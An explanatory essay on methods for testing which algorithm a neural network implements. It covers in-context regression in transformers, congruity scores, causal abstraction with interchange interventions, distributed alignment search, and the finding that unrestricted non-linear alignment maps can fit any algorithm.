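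It is also unclear how different the two models are. Each state of the mimic has a counterpart in the original, so one might call them a single procedure in two notations, and Anderson sympathised with the view that the distinction becomes almost meaningless. Marr would have disagreed, because he placed the choice of notation at the algorithmic level. Insertion sort and mergesort differ more than Anderson's models, since their steps don't match in this way, but someone who sees only the sorted lists still cannot tell them apart.

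Psychologists have sometimes responded by giving up on the algorithm. *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain* (Love, 2015) quotes Anderson's later view, from 1991, that mechanisms which implement the same rational solution "are the same". Love disagrees, and recommends using brain data to choose between algorithms. He describes research in which people learned to sort items into two categories using a rule with some exceptions. The researchers fitted a model to people's choices and used it to calculate a recognition strength for each item. Activity in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, followed this measure. Such a match supports the model only if one assumes, as Love does, that an algorithm's quantities should have counterparts in the brain. In a trained network, researchers can go further and change the activation that is supposed to carry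 the quantity.

### Transformers that do regression

A dispute about small transformers shows how much outputs and internal evidence can each reveal about a network's algorithm. Researchers train a transformer on prompts containing pairs of inputs *x* and outputs *y*, related by a hidden linear rule that differs from prompt to prompt. The transformer has to predict *y* for a final *x*. Its weights stay the same across prompts, so it has to work out each new rule during the forward pass.

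In 2022 Ekin Akyürek and colleagues proved in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* that a transformer could fit a linear model to examples in its prompt by gradient descent or by ridge regression, which finds the best fit with a penalty on large coefficients. They also found that the standard method trained transformers matched most closely depended on the number of layers and the noise in the data. In the same year Johannes von Oswald and colleagues, in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, constructed weights with which one simplified attention layer performs exactly one step of gradient descent. A trained layer of this kind behaved almost exactly like their construction. In 2023 Deqing Fu and colleagues reported that deeper transformers behave more like an iterative version of Newton's method, which approaches the answer much faster than gradient descent.

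These claims are not all rivals. Ridge regression specifies an answer, and many procedures can compute it, so saying that a transformer matches ridge regression is mostly a claim about the function it computes. Gradient descent and Newton's method are procedures, but their answers overlap. Suppose each *x* is a single number and the rule is y = wx. Let *s* be the sum of the squared *x* values in the prompt and w₀ the best-fitting *w*. Gradient descent that starts from zero with step size η has, after *t* steps, reached

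w = w₀ · [1 − (1 − ηs)^t]

Newton's method can instead approximate 1/s by a number *m*, replacing *m* with 2m − sm² in each round. If it starts from m = η, then after *k* rounds it has reached

w = w₀ · [1 − (1 − ηs)^(2^k)]

Three rounds of Newton's method therefore give exactly the answer that gradient descent gives after 8 steps, and six rounds give the answer it gives after 64. Gradient descent also produces every intermediate answer that Newton's method does, but after more steps. A close match between a transformer's final predictions and those of either method is therefore weak evidence about which method the transformer uses.

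Fu and colleagues instead read a prediction from each successive layer to measure the rate of progress. They found that a middle layer advanced by about three iterations of Newton's method, while the number of gradient descent steps needed to match a layer grew exponentially with its depth. The transformers also did well on inputs that varied far more in some directions than in others, which greatly slows gradient descent. Since each layer in von Oswald and colleagues' construction performs one gradient step, plain gradient descent is a poor account of these deeper models. Von Oswald and colleagues had also found that deeper transformers outperformed plain gradient descent, and attributed this to a learned correction for the shape of the loss.

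This is close to the kind of argument Pylyshyn wanted, because the layers put a fixed limit on how much the transformer can do at a time. But any other procedure that converged as quickly as Newton's method would pass the same test. Akyürek and colleagues looked for more specific evidence by training probes, which are small models that predict a quantity from the activations. They recovered the coefficients of the fitted rule from the later layers. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but interventions are needed to test whether the transformer uses it.

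### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Each side in the regression dispute began with a named method, but Sun and Toneva ask whether two networks share an algorithm that nobody has yet identified. They prefer the word "interpretation", meaning an algorithm stated at a chosen level of detail. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

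They prove that a definition of "same algorithm" must specify a level of detail. Any two networks that compute the same function share a description at the coarsest level, a single step from input to output. A larger network can also run both in parallel and average their answers, and each original is then a correct higher-level description of it. If sharing a description at some level were enough, all networks with the same outputs would run the same algorithm. This complements Blass and colleagues' argument by showing what goes wrong when the level is left unspecified.

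Enumerating every implementation of an unknown algorithm is impossible, so Sun and Toneva use an approximation called congruity. They change components of network A that do not affect the behaviour in question, producing a variant that should still run the same algorithm. They then check whether A's activations resemble the variant's more than network B's, measuring resemblance by how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other. If A and B share an algorithm, the variant should be the closer match only about half the time, and the congruity score is close to 1. If the variant is always the closer match, in both directions, the score is 0.

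They first tried this on a case where they knew the answer. The task was to say whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and they wrote six algorithms for it. One sorts the list in descending order, adds to each number its position, counting from zero, and checks that the sums are equal. For example, 3, 1, 2 is sorted into 3, 2, 1, and the sums are 3, 3, 3. Another replaces each number with a count of the smaller numbers in the list and looks for repeats.

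For each algorithm, the researchers made 100 transformers of different sizes, all at least 96 per cent accurate. Congruity was high between transformers with the same algorithm and low between those with different algorithms, though the four algorithms out of six that begin by sorting averaged 0.43 with one another, compared with 0.01 with the other two. The score therefore reflects partial similarity, which is appropriate because Blass and colleagues had found that whether two algorithms are the same is a matter of degree. However, the test favoured the score, because the researchers had trained the transformers to respond to internal changes as the hand-written originals would.

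The test on trained language models was less controlled. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Earlier circuit research had found that two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2 handle such sentences one way and the Pythia models, which come in many sizes, another way. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If the result holds up, researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply what they learn to one many times larger. But models in a family also share training data and much of their design, which could by itself make their activations similar. Two of the smaller Pythia models also resembled GPT-2 more than expected, and Sun and Toneva do not know why.

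They also compared two tasks within GPT-2, predicting the next word and naming a word's part of speech. Congruity was 0.48 across all predicted words and symbols. It was higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend mostly on grammar, and no different for articles and prepositions. The results fit their expectations, but here they had no known algorithm to check the score against.

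Congruity still depends on human choices. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that the changes researchers make to produce the variants determine the level of detail of the comparison. A high score also does not identify the shared algorithm. To identify it, researchers have to propose a candidate, usually a causal model (a set of variables with a rule for each), and test it on one of the networks.

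## Testing whether a network implements an algorithm

Causal abstraction is one way to test a candidate algorithm. Researchers search for the algorithm's variables in the network's activations, make matching changes to the algorithm and the network, and compare the results. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* calls this order "what-then-where" because researchers specify the algorithm before looking for it in the network.

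### Two causal models

The standard example is a task that psychologists have given to children, chimpanzees and pigeons. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the objects match in both pairs or differ in both pairs. The correct answer is yes for two squares beside two smiling faces, and also for a square and a circle beside a smile and a frown. The correct answer is no for two squares beside a smile and a frown. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a version in which each object is a 0 or a 1.

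The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. As a causal model it has four input variables, A₁ to A₄, and three others:

B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0

B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, otherwise 0

C = 1 (yes) if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0 (no)

Intervening on a variable means overriding its rule and holding it at a chosen value. Holding B₂ at 1, for instance, stops the last two inputs from affecting C, which then depends only on whether the first two match.

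A network is also a causal model, with its units as the variables and its weights and activation functions as the rules. Geiger, Harding and Icard leave the definition of "algorithm" open and require only that a candidate have variables that can be intervened on. Their test therefore avoids the dispute over when two algorithms are the same, but whoever writes the candidate still determines its level of detail by choosing its variables.

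### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard also wrote the weights of a small network for this task. It uses the function ReLU(n) = max(0, n), which turns negative numbers into zero. The first hidden layer has four units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)  h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄)  h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

If x₁ and x₂ match, h₁ and h₂ are both 0. If they differ, one of the two units is 1 and the other is 0. The sum h₁ + h₂ is therefore a = |x₁ − x₂|, and likewise h₃ + h₄ is b = |x₃ − x₄|. A second hidden layer of four units computes ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), a and b, and the output unit combines them:

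y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

An output of zero means yes, and anything above zero means no.

| Pairs | a, b | Before the final ReLU | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both match | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Only one matches | 1, 0 or 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | No |
| Neither matches | 1, 1 | −1.98 | 0 | Yes |

The minus sign before 0.99 is essential. With a plus sign, two mismatched pairs would give 1.98, and the network would wrongly answer no.

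The network is right on all 16 inputs, but any correct procedure would be, so its accuracy doesn't show which algorithm it uses. Testing for this particular algorithm requires an alignment map, which translates activations into values of the algorithm's variables. Here the map sets B₁ to 1 if h₁ and h₂ are equal and to 0 if not, and sets B₂ from h₃ and h₄ in the same way. It takes C from y and doesn't use the second hidden layer.

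An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source. In this example, the base is (1,1,1,1) and the source is (1,0,1,1). On the base, all four units in the first hidden layer are 0 and the answer is yes. On the source, h₁ is 1. The intervention runs the network on the base again, but gives h₁ and h₂ the values they had on the source. This makes a = 1 and b = 0, so the output is 0.01 and the answer changes to no. In the algorithm, the matching intervention runs the base with B₁ set to its source value, 0. B₂ is still 1, so C becomes 0 and the answer is also no.

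This example is a little too easy, because the source alone would have produced a no. The source (1,0,0,1) makes a better test. Both of its pairs are mismatched, so the network outputs yes for both the source and the base. If we transfer only h₁ and h₂, the network has one mismatched pair and one matched pair, and the output is again 0.01, which matches the algorithm's no. Neither input alone produces a no, so the agreement is evidence about how the network combines the two comparisons.

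The network and the algorithm agree after every interchange of this kind, because *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1 after the swap and the table covers all the combinations.

The algorithm is accurate for states that inputs can produce, but it may fail when someone forces other values on the units. Suppose h₁ and h₂ are both set to 1 and the last two inputs match. Under the map, equal units mean that the first pair is the same, so the algorithm outputs yes. The network outputs 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which means no. No input can produce this state, since x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ cannot both be positive. Interchange interventions never create it either, because they copy both units together from a real run.

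### Constructive abstraction and its score

Several definitions go by the name of causal abstraction, as *Parasite Features* (2026) notes. The hand-built network satisfies a strict one called constructive abstraction. Each variable of the algorithm gets its own set of the network's units, with no overlap between the sets, and a function that turns the activations of that set into a value of the variable. Some units may belong to no set. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if, for every intervention *i* that the map can translate,

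τ(N_i) = A_ω(i)

Here N_i is the state of the network after intervention i, τ is the alignment map, ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm, and A_ω(i) is the state of the algorithm after ω(i). Intervening on the network and translating the result with τ must give the same values as translating the intervention with ω and carrying it out on the algorithm.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) shows that every such map combines three ways of discarding detail. It can drop variables, merge several variables into one, and merge several values into one. The map for the small network drops the second hidden layer, merges h₁ with h₂ and h₃ with h₄, and then treats the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the same value, "different". This last step discards which object in a mismatched pair is larger, which the network represents but the algorithm doesn't use.

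Researchers can check small networks exhaustively. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues built a larger version of this network for three shapes, which gives 3⁴ = 81 possible inputs. Changing both intermediate variables at once takes a base and two sources, so there are 81³ = 531,441 cases, and they confirmed by computer that the algorithm held. For a trained network with far more inputs, researchers test a sample and report the interchange-intervention accuracy:

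IIA = (1/n) Σ [ τ(N(b; H ← H(s))) = A(b; V ← V(s)) ]

The sum runs over *n* pairs of a base input *b* and a source input *s*. N(b; H ← H(s)) is the network's output on the base when the activations *H* are set to the values they take on the source, and A(b; V ← V(s)) is the algorithm's output on the base when its variable *V* is set to its value on the source. The bracketed term is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the IIA is the fraction of inputs on which the network's and the algorithm's ordinary outputs agree.

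A score of 0.5 on this task is no evidence that the network implements the algorithm. With random binary inputs, the source pair has the same relation as the base pair half the time, and in those cases the algorithm predicts no change in the output. Swapping a unit with no influence on the output would therefore produce a score of 0.5 on a network that performs the task perfectly.

### Recoding the activations

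The hand-built network has a separate group of units for each variable. Training rarely produces such a tidy arrangement, and gradient descent tends to spread a quantity over many units and to give each unit several roles. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network for logical "and", which should answer true only if both inputs are 1. Its two hidden units are

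g₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°

g₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

and it answers true if g₁ + g₂ − 1.8 is positive. This gives the right answer on all four inputs.

The candidate algorithm copies each input into its own variable and returns true if both are true. Suppose we align the first variable with g₁, and take (0,1) as the base and (1,1) as the source. Replacing the first variable's base value with its source value makes both variables true, so the algorithm returns true. In the network, the same replacement changes g₁ from −0.34 to 0.60 and leaves g₂ at 0.94. The total is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network outputs false and the test fails.

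However, the two hidden units are only the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If we rotate the activations back, we recover exactly x₁ and x₂. We can then replace the first coordinate with its source value, rotate the result forward again and let the network continue. The hidden units now have the values 0.60 and 1.28, the total is 0.08, and the network outputs true. The algorithm was a good description of the network, and the earlier test failed only because we looked for each variable in a single unit.

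Rotating the coordinates is an example of what Geiger, Harding and Icard call a translation, a one-to-one recoding of a model's variables that loses no information. They call their account of implementation abstraction under translation. On this account, a network implements an algorithm, relative to a chosen class of translations, if some translation in that class recodes the network so that the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the recoded network.

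### Why the class of translations matters

Whether a system implements an algorithm can depend entirely on which translations one allows. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit for the same-or-different task with two intermediate variables. D₁ records whether the first two inputs match. D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output C copies D₂. D₁ has no effect on anything, so the circuit does not seem to work by comparing the results of two comparisons.

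But we can recode the circuit's variables. Let B₁ be D₁, and let B₂ be 1 if D₁ and D₂ are equal and 0 otherwise. This recoding is one-to-one, because we can recover D₂ from B₁ and B₂. D₁ records whether the first pair matches, and D₂ records whether the two pairs have the same relation, so B₂ is 1 exactly when the last two inputs match. C is 1 exactly when B₁ and B₂ are equal. After recoding, the circuit has the same variables and rules as the algorithm that compares the pairs one at a time.

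Interventions on the recoded variables correspond to unusual operations on the original circuit. Setting B₁ to 1 requires holding D₁ at 1 and replacing the rule for D₂ with one that depends only on the last two inputs. The circuit implements the pairwise algorithm if the class of translations allows this, but not if each variable must be recoded separately.

Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept even the permissive verdict. Someone who knows the translation can control the circuit exactly as the algorithm predicts, and can change one variable without disturbing the others. They regard this as enough for implementation, but not always for a good explanation, which should also help to predict behaviour on new inputs. Their position is consistent, but it makes the claim that a network implements an algorithm much weaker than it sounds. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter,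 Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under some further assumptions, if any translation is allowed, every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. The claim is therefore informative only when the allowed translations are restricted.

In practice, most researchers allow only linear translations, such as rotations. A common reason is that later parts of the network can easily read out information that a linear map can recover. This is plausible for networks like those above, because each layer begins by taking weighted sums of the activations before it, but it does not hold everywhere. Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks stored each symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's size, and a linear map cannot separate the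 two. Geiger, Harding and Icard, who cite this example, knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model.

### A trained network

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested a network that had learned the same-or-different task from examples. It had three layers, and each object was a list of random numbers. After training on 1.92 million examples, it answered perfectly, even for objects it had never seen. You can't tell by looking at the weights whether the network compares the pairs separately.

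To test this, the researchers used distributed alignment search. In each interchange, they rotated a layer's activations, replaced some of the rotated coordinates with those from a source input, rotated back, and let the network finish. They kept the network's weights fixed and used gradient descent to find a rotation that made the network's outputs agree more often with the algorithm's. They trained each rotation on 640,000 examples.

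They compared three candidate algorithms. One computes the relation within each pair and compares the two, as above. Another computes the relation in the first pair and does everything else in one step. The last just stores the identity of the first object and leaves all the work to the final step. As a baseline they searched for alignments with groups of neighbouring units. They also took the learned rotation and found the nearest map that used individual units. The IIA in the first layer was as follows, where the figure for the rotation is the best from several layer sizes and numbers of coordinates:

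| Variables in the algorithm | Groups of neighbouring units | Nearest map to individual units | Learned rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both relations | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| First relation only | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The score of 1.00 came from a network with 16 units per layer, in which each relation took up eight of the rotated coordinates. With only one coordinate per relation, the score was still 0.88. The researchers measured these scores on the data they used to train the rotations and reported the best of three runs for each, so the scores are somewhat inflated. Even so, the gap between 0.73 and 1.00 is large, and the failure of the identity algorithm shows that a rotation cannot make every candidate algorithm fit this network.

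The comparison with individual units is not conclusive. There are 12,870 ways to choose 8 units out of 16, and the search tried only groups of neighbouring units, so it could have missed a better group. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment with a search that added the most helpful units one at a time, and unit-based maps still generally did worst. This makes a missed group less likely but does not rule it out.

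The two algorithms can both score highly because one is a less detailed version of the other. An algorithm that computes only the first relation and then does the rest in one step is the pairwise algorithm with B₂ left out, so a network that runs the pairwise algorithm should pass the test for both.

Researchers now apply the same procedure to language models. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), for example, uses it to study how Meta's Llama model reasons about concepts that form a cycle. The method learns a small set of directions in the activation vector that should carry the variable, instead of rotating the whole vector.

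### What a high score establishes

A perfect score means that the chosen activations affect the output just as the algorithm's variable would in every interchange tried. This is much stronger evidence than a probe gives, but it does not show that the network has already computed the variable at that point. Suppose the first hidden layer only copied its four inputs, and all the comparing happened later. We could align B₁ with the copies of x₁ and x₂ together, and read it as 1 if they are equal. Transferring both copies from a source input would also transfer whether they are equal, so the pairwise algorithm would score 1.00.

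Geiger, Wu and colleagues found something like this in BERT, a language model from Google. They used a version trained to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. For instance, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies "A man is talking to someone in a car". Negation reverses the direction, so not playing instruments implies not playing sitars. The candidate algorithm has one variable for whether the first word implies the second and one for whether the sentences contain a negation. In the ninth of BERT's 12 layers, the IIA was 1.00. The researchers then applied a second rotation to the coordinates they had aligned with the relation between the words, and could extract the identity of a single word with an IIA of up to 0.98. They concluded that BERT was storing the two words rather than the relation between them.

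When the researchers ran the same check on the same-or-different network, however, they found no separate representation of the first object that they could swap within the coordinates for the first relation, and the scores stayed at about 0.5. This supports their view that the network represents "same" and "different" separately from the objects. But a failed search for a rotation is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the object's identity could be present in a form that a rotation cannot isolate.

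Learning a map may also create some of the agreement being measured. Geiger, Wu and colleagues checked for this by running their search on untrained networks, whose accuracy was at chance. The IIA did not rise above chance when the hidden layers were small, but it did when they were far larger than the 16 numbers in the input, because the search had many more random mechanisms to choose from. More flexible maps make this problem worse. When Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network, the IIA on an untrained network for the same task exceeded 0.8.

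Sutter and colleagues' results also undermine a conclusion about where the network computes the relations. With rotations, the scores for both relations fell to 0.67 or less in the second layer of Geiger, Wu and colleagues' networks and to about 0.5 in the third. With non-linear maps, Sutter and colleagues got nearly perfect scores in every layer. The fall therefore shows that rotations could no longer separate the relations, but not that the network had already combined them.

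An IIA between 0.5 and 1 is ambiguous. A score of 0.9 could mean that the algorithm is slightly wrong everywhere, or exactly right for most inputs and useless for the rest. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) addresses this by dividing the inputs into groups where the algorithm holds and a remainder where it fails. In a small logic task, the paper uses the remainder to revise the algorithm and then repeats the test, so a low score can lead to new hypotheses.

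A perfect score also does not guarantee that the algorithm is simpler than the network. Sun and Toneva point out that any circuit counts as an interpretation of itself if the map leaves every variable unchanged. The test covers only algorithms that someone has proposed, and more than one algorithm may fit the same network.

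## How many algorithms fit the same network

Philosophers worried about a more extreme version of this problem before there were trained networks to test. They asked whether any object could fail to run a given program.

### Stones and walls

In *Representation and Reality*, Hilary Putnam (1988) argued that every ordinary object runs every program of a certain simple kind. For example, a program might receive no input and alternate between two states, A and B, once a minute. A stone is in a slightly different physical state each minute. If we call its states during the odd-numbered minutes "A" and the rest "B", the stone passes through the program's states in the right order. John Searle (1992) made a similar claim in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, suggesting that the wall behind him contained so many moving molecules that some pattern among them matched the structure of WordStar, a word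 processor of the time. If these "triviality arguments", as philosophers call them, are sound, it is trivial to say that a brain or a machine runs a program, because everything does.

David Chalmers (1996) replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that a matching sequence of states is not enough. The mapping for the stone covers only what the stone did, not what it would have done if it had started in state B. Chalmers also held that the state of an interesting program has several components. Each must correspond to a separate part of the object, and the parts must affect one another as the program requires, even in combinations that never occur. A stone is very unlikely to meet this condition.

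Geiger, Harding and Icard find this reply compelling, and causal abstraction makes it more precise. Interventions test counterfactuals, and constructive abstraction gives each variable its own set of units. But the reply works only if researchers fix the parts before they look for the program. A network's units are the obvious choice. When researchers rotate the activations, they replace the units with new coordinates chosen to fit the algorithm. It therefore matters how many algorithms pass when the parts are the network's own units, and whether any fail when researchers may choose the parts freely.

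### Counting algorithms in a tiny network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports exhaustive searches of networks small enough to allow them. In the main example, a network with two hidden layers of three units each computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and otherwise 0. The candidate algorithms consist of logic gates, simple operations on zeros and ones such as "and", "or" and "not". A mapping assigns each intermediate gate to a group of units, without rotating their activations.

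The researchers wrote two candidate algorithms and tried every assignment of the algorithms' gates to the network's units. Both algorithms reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1, through a total of 159 mappings, counting only those that no other mapping extends.

They also worked in the opposite order, which the paper calls "where-then-what". They deleted units and connections in every possible combination and kept the 85 circuits that still computed XOR. They then looked for gates that matched the activations of each unit in a circuit, working forward layer by layer, and found an average of 535.8 complete sets of gates per circuit, or 45,543 in total for this one network.

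These numbers grew quickly with network size. The researchers trained many networks on single logic gates, with two to five units in each hidden layer. From the narrowest networks to the widest, the median number of gate readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings for candidate algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one gate reading. The true numbers of circuits and readings are higher, because the researchers skipped the larger circuits to keep the search manageable.

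### What the counts include

The paper treats two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The second case accounts for much of the total. Among networks with three units per hidden layer, trained on one gate, an average of 2.7 algorithms fitted each network through an average of 9.9 mappings. If two units both carry the information that at least one input is on, a mapping that uses the first and a mapping that uses the second may describe a network that computes the same thing twice. The two mappings would conflict about location only if each were meant as a complete description of the network.

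Even 2.7 may be too high. For a second XOR network of the same size, the researchers tested 56 logical formulas, and 52 of them failed. The four that passed were:

1. At least one input is on, and not both.
2. It is not the case that both are on or neither is.
3. It is not the case that both are on or neither is, and at least one is on.
4. It is not the case that both are on or neither is, or that neither is.

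The first and second formulas use the same units and differ only in which activations they label 1 and which they label 0. The unit that means "not both" in the first formula means "both" in the second, and the unit that means "at least one" in the first means "neither" in the second. The third and fourth formulas are related in the same way. Both compute the answer and then check again that at least one input is on, which never changes the answer on an ordinary run. Marr put the choice of notation at the algorithmic level, so he might have counted four algorithms. It seems more natural to count two, one of which has a redundant step.

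The much larger numbers of gate readings have another source, the choice of how to reduce a unit's activations to a gate's two values. The paper lists all 24 readings of one circuit in this network. Two units in the circuit's first hidden layer have activations that fall into three bands, for no inputs on, one input on and both on. To read such a unit as a gate, the researchers must cut the three bands into two groups, which they can do in two places. One cut makes the unit a "not both" gate, and the other makes it a "neither" gate. Half of the 24 readings use one cut for the first unit and the other cut for the second, and the rest do the reverse. An algorithm with a variable for the number of inputs that are on (0, 1 or 2) would not require this choice.

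The rest of the variety comes from situations that never arise. Suppose we read the first unit, P, as "not both" and the second, Q, as "neither". A unit in the next layer is on unless both inputs are on. It could be computing "P or Q", or it could be copying P:

| Inputs on | P | Q | Next unit | "P or Q" | Copy of P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
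| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 1 | Not checked | 1 | 0 |

The two readings disagree only in the last row, which would require both inputs to be on and off at once. The researchers compared gates with the activations that real inputs produce, so they counted both readings. An intervention could decide between them. We could set P to its value from a run with both inputs on, set Q to its value from a run with neither on, and see what the next unit does. Many of the 45,543 readings of the first network may therefore be distinguishable with a few more experiments.

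The algorithms that reached an IIA of 1 had already been tested with interventions, but XOR allows few of them. It has four inputs, which gives 16 pairs of base and source for each variable, and four of those pairs are uninformative because the base and source are the same. A wrong algorithm is much more likely to pass the remaining 12 interchanges than the thousands that researchers can run on a richer task.

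### Richer tasks and larger networks

If so many explanations fit because networks have spare capacity and the tasks are easy, harder tasks should reduce the number, since a network with more to do has fewer idle units. The researchers trained networks with three units per hidden layer to compute up to six gates at once from the same two inputs. As they expected, the number of explanations per gate fell significantly from one gate to four, but it did not change significantly after that. Training until the loss was 0.00001 or lower also slightly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted. However, several explanations also fitted untrained networks whose random weights happened to compute a gate, so the existence of multiple explanations does not depend on stopping training too early.

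For a less artificial case, the researchers trained a network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. It had two hidden layers of 128 units followed by three layers of three units. They could not search the whole network, so they searched only the last part, which took three numbers from the earlier layers and produced the answer. This part contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. If the earlier part contains any valid circuit, each of the 3,209 can be attached to it, so the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits.

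The digit experiment shows that many circuits can fit a network with a realistic input, but it does not show that many different algorithms can. The part of the network searched was also about as small as the XOR network, because it was designed to be searchable. Language models have far more spare units than these networks, but they also have far more tasks to perform. The XOR results suggest that these two differences have opposite effects on how many explanations fit, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

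*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* suggests that researchers might give up on uniqueness and ask only that an explanation predict the network's behaviour and help people to control it. Physicists, for example, use whichever of the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics is convenient, because the two make identical predictions even though they describe a moving body with different basic quantities. Researchers who still want a single explanation need stricter criteria than a perfect IIA. Preferring the smallest circuit was not enough to select one explanation in these experiments.

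### A map that fits any algorithm

All these mappings used the network's own units, which is the most restrictive choice available. Sutter and colleagues investigated the least restrictive one, in which an alignment map may recode each layer's activations in any one-to-one way. Their proof that every network which performs a task then matches every algorithm for it rests on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
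- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- For every layer and every possible output, some activations in that layer would lead to that output.
- The layers have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the correct answer to every input.

None of these conditions is very demanding for a language model that can do the task. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second holds almost surely for a transformer with random weights, if its arithmetic is exact. The third can fail in principle, because a model with a very large vocabulary may be unable to output some words. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this rarely happens.

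A small example shows how the proof works. A layer has two units, and the task has four possible inputs, numbered 1 to 4. We want to show that the network runs some algorithm with an internal variable V. The map recodes the activations produced by input 1 as (1, 1), those produced by input 2 as (2, 2), and so on. We assign V to the first coordinate and leave the second as a spare. Each coordinate identifies the input by itself, so we can work out V from the first one, whatever V is.

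If input 3 is the base and input 2 is the source, replacing the first coordinate gives (2, 3), which no input produces. The map has to turn this pair back into activations so that the network can continue, but we have not yet specified which ones. To do so, we calculate the algorithm's answer when V has its value from input 2 and everything else comes from input 3. By the third assumption, some activations make the network give that answer, so we define the map to turn (2, 3) into those. Doing the same for all 12 mixed pairs like (2, 3) makes the network agree with the algorithm after every interchange.

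The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer. It requires the inputs to be countable, so that there are only countably many mixed states to place. Uncountably many activations lead to each output, so unused ones never run out.

The map in this construction is a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. We could match a different algorithm by changing the table and leaving the network alone. A perfect score would therefore show only that the network can do the task. Chalmers's objection to the stone no longer helps, at least for interchange interventions, because the map gives the right result for all of them, including those that create states the network never enters by itself. Only his demand for separate parts still has force, and an unrestricted map lets us invent the parts.

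### Language models that cannot do the task

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained flexible maps made from reversible neural networks. They used the same-or-different task and the naming task from earlier circuit research, which has sentences like the one about John, Mary and the drink.

Their candidate algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is mentioned first or second. The algorithm then names the other person. They tested it on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest models, with 160 million and 410 million, learned the task.

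With a flexible map, the algorithm reached an IIA of 100 per cent on randomly initialised models of every size, before any training. The theorem does not cover this case, since it assumes that the network can do the task. A model that cannot name the right person can still match an algorithm that can, because after an interchange the model continues from activations that the map has supplied, and the map has learned which activations lead to which name.

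Sutter and colleagues also followed the largest model through its training. It began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but their most complex map, with eight layers, scored close to 100 per cent even before then and throughout the rest of training. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training. The scores of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, and came close to perfect only when training was complete.

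In practice, even a flexible map cannot match every algorithm. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with entirely different names, the IIA was low, presumably because the map had learned facts about particular names, as a lookup table would. On the same-or-different task, a flexible map reached an IIA of only about 50 per cent for the algorithm that stores the first object's identity, although the activations contained that information. Sutter and colleagues attribute this failure to their map's limited capacity, so whether a map succeeds may depend on its size as much as on the network.

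### Keeping the map linear

The obvious response is to allow only linear maps, which cannot act as lookup tables. On two coordinates, for instance, a linear map's effect on any two states that do not lie on the same line through the origin determines its effect on all the others, so it cannot send each of the 12 mixed states in the example wherever the algorithm requires. A useful test must also be able to fail, and tests limited to linear maps can. Rotations, which are linear, could not make the first-object algorithm fit the same-or-different network, or make the naming algorithm fit the untrained language models perfectly.

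Linear maps will miss any variable that a network encodes non-linearly, and how much they miss depends on what counts as non-linear. Sutter and colleagues cite a finding by Joshua Engels and colleagues that language models place the days of the week around a circle, and another by Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark that models place numbers along a helix. A single direction cannot capture a circle, but a rotation can give the variable both coordinates of the plane the circle lies in, and an interchange can then replace them together. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn have argued that such cases are compatible with linear representation, which they take to concern how features add and scale, not how many dimensions they have.

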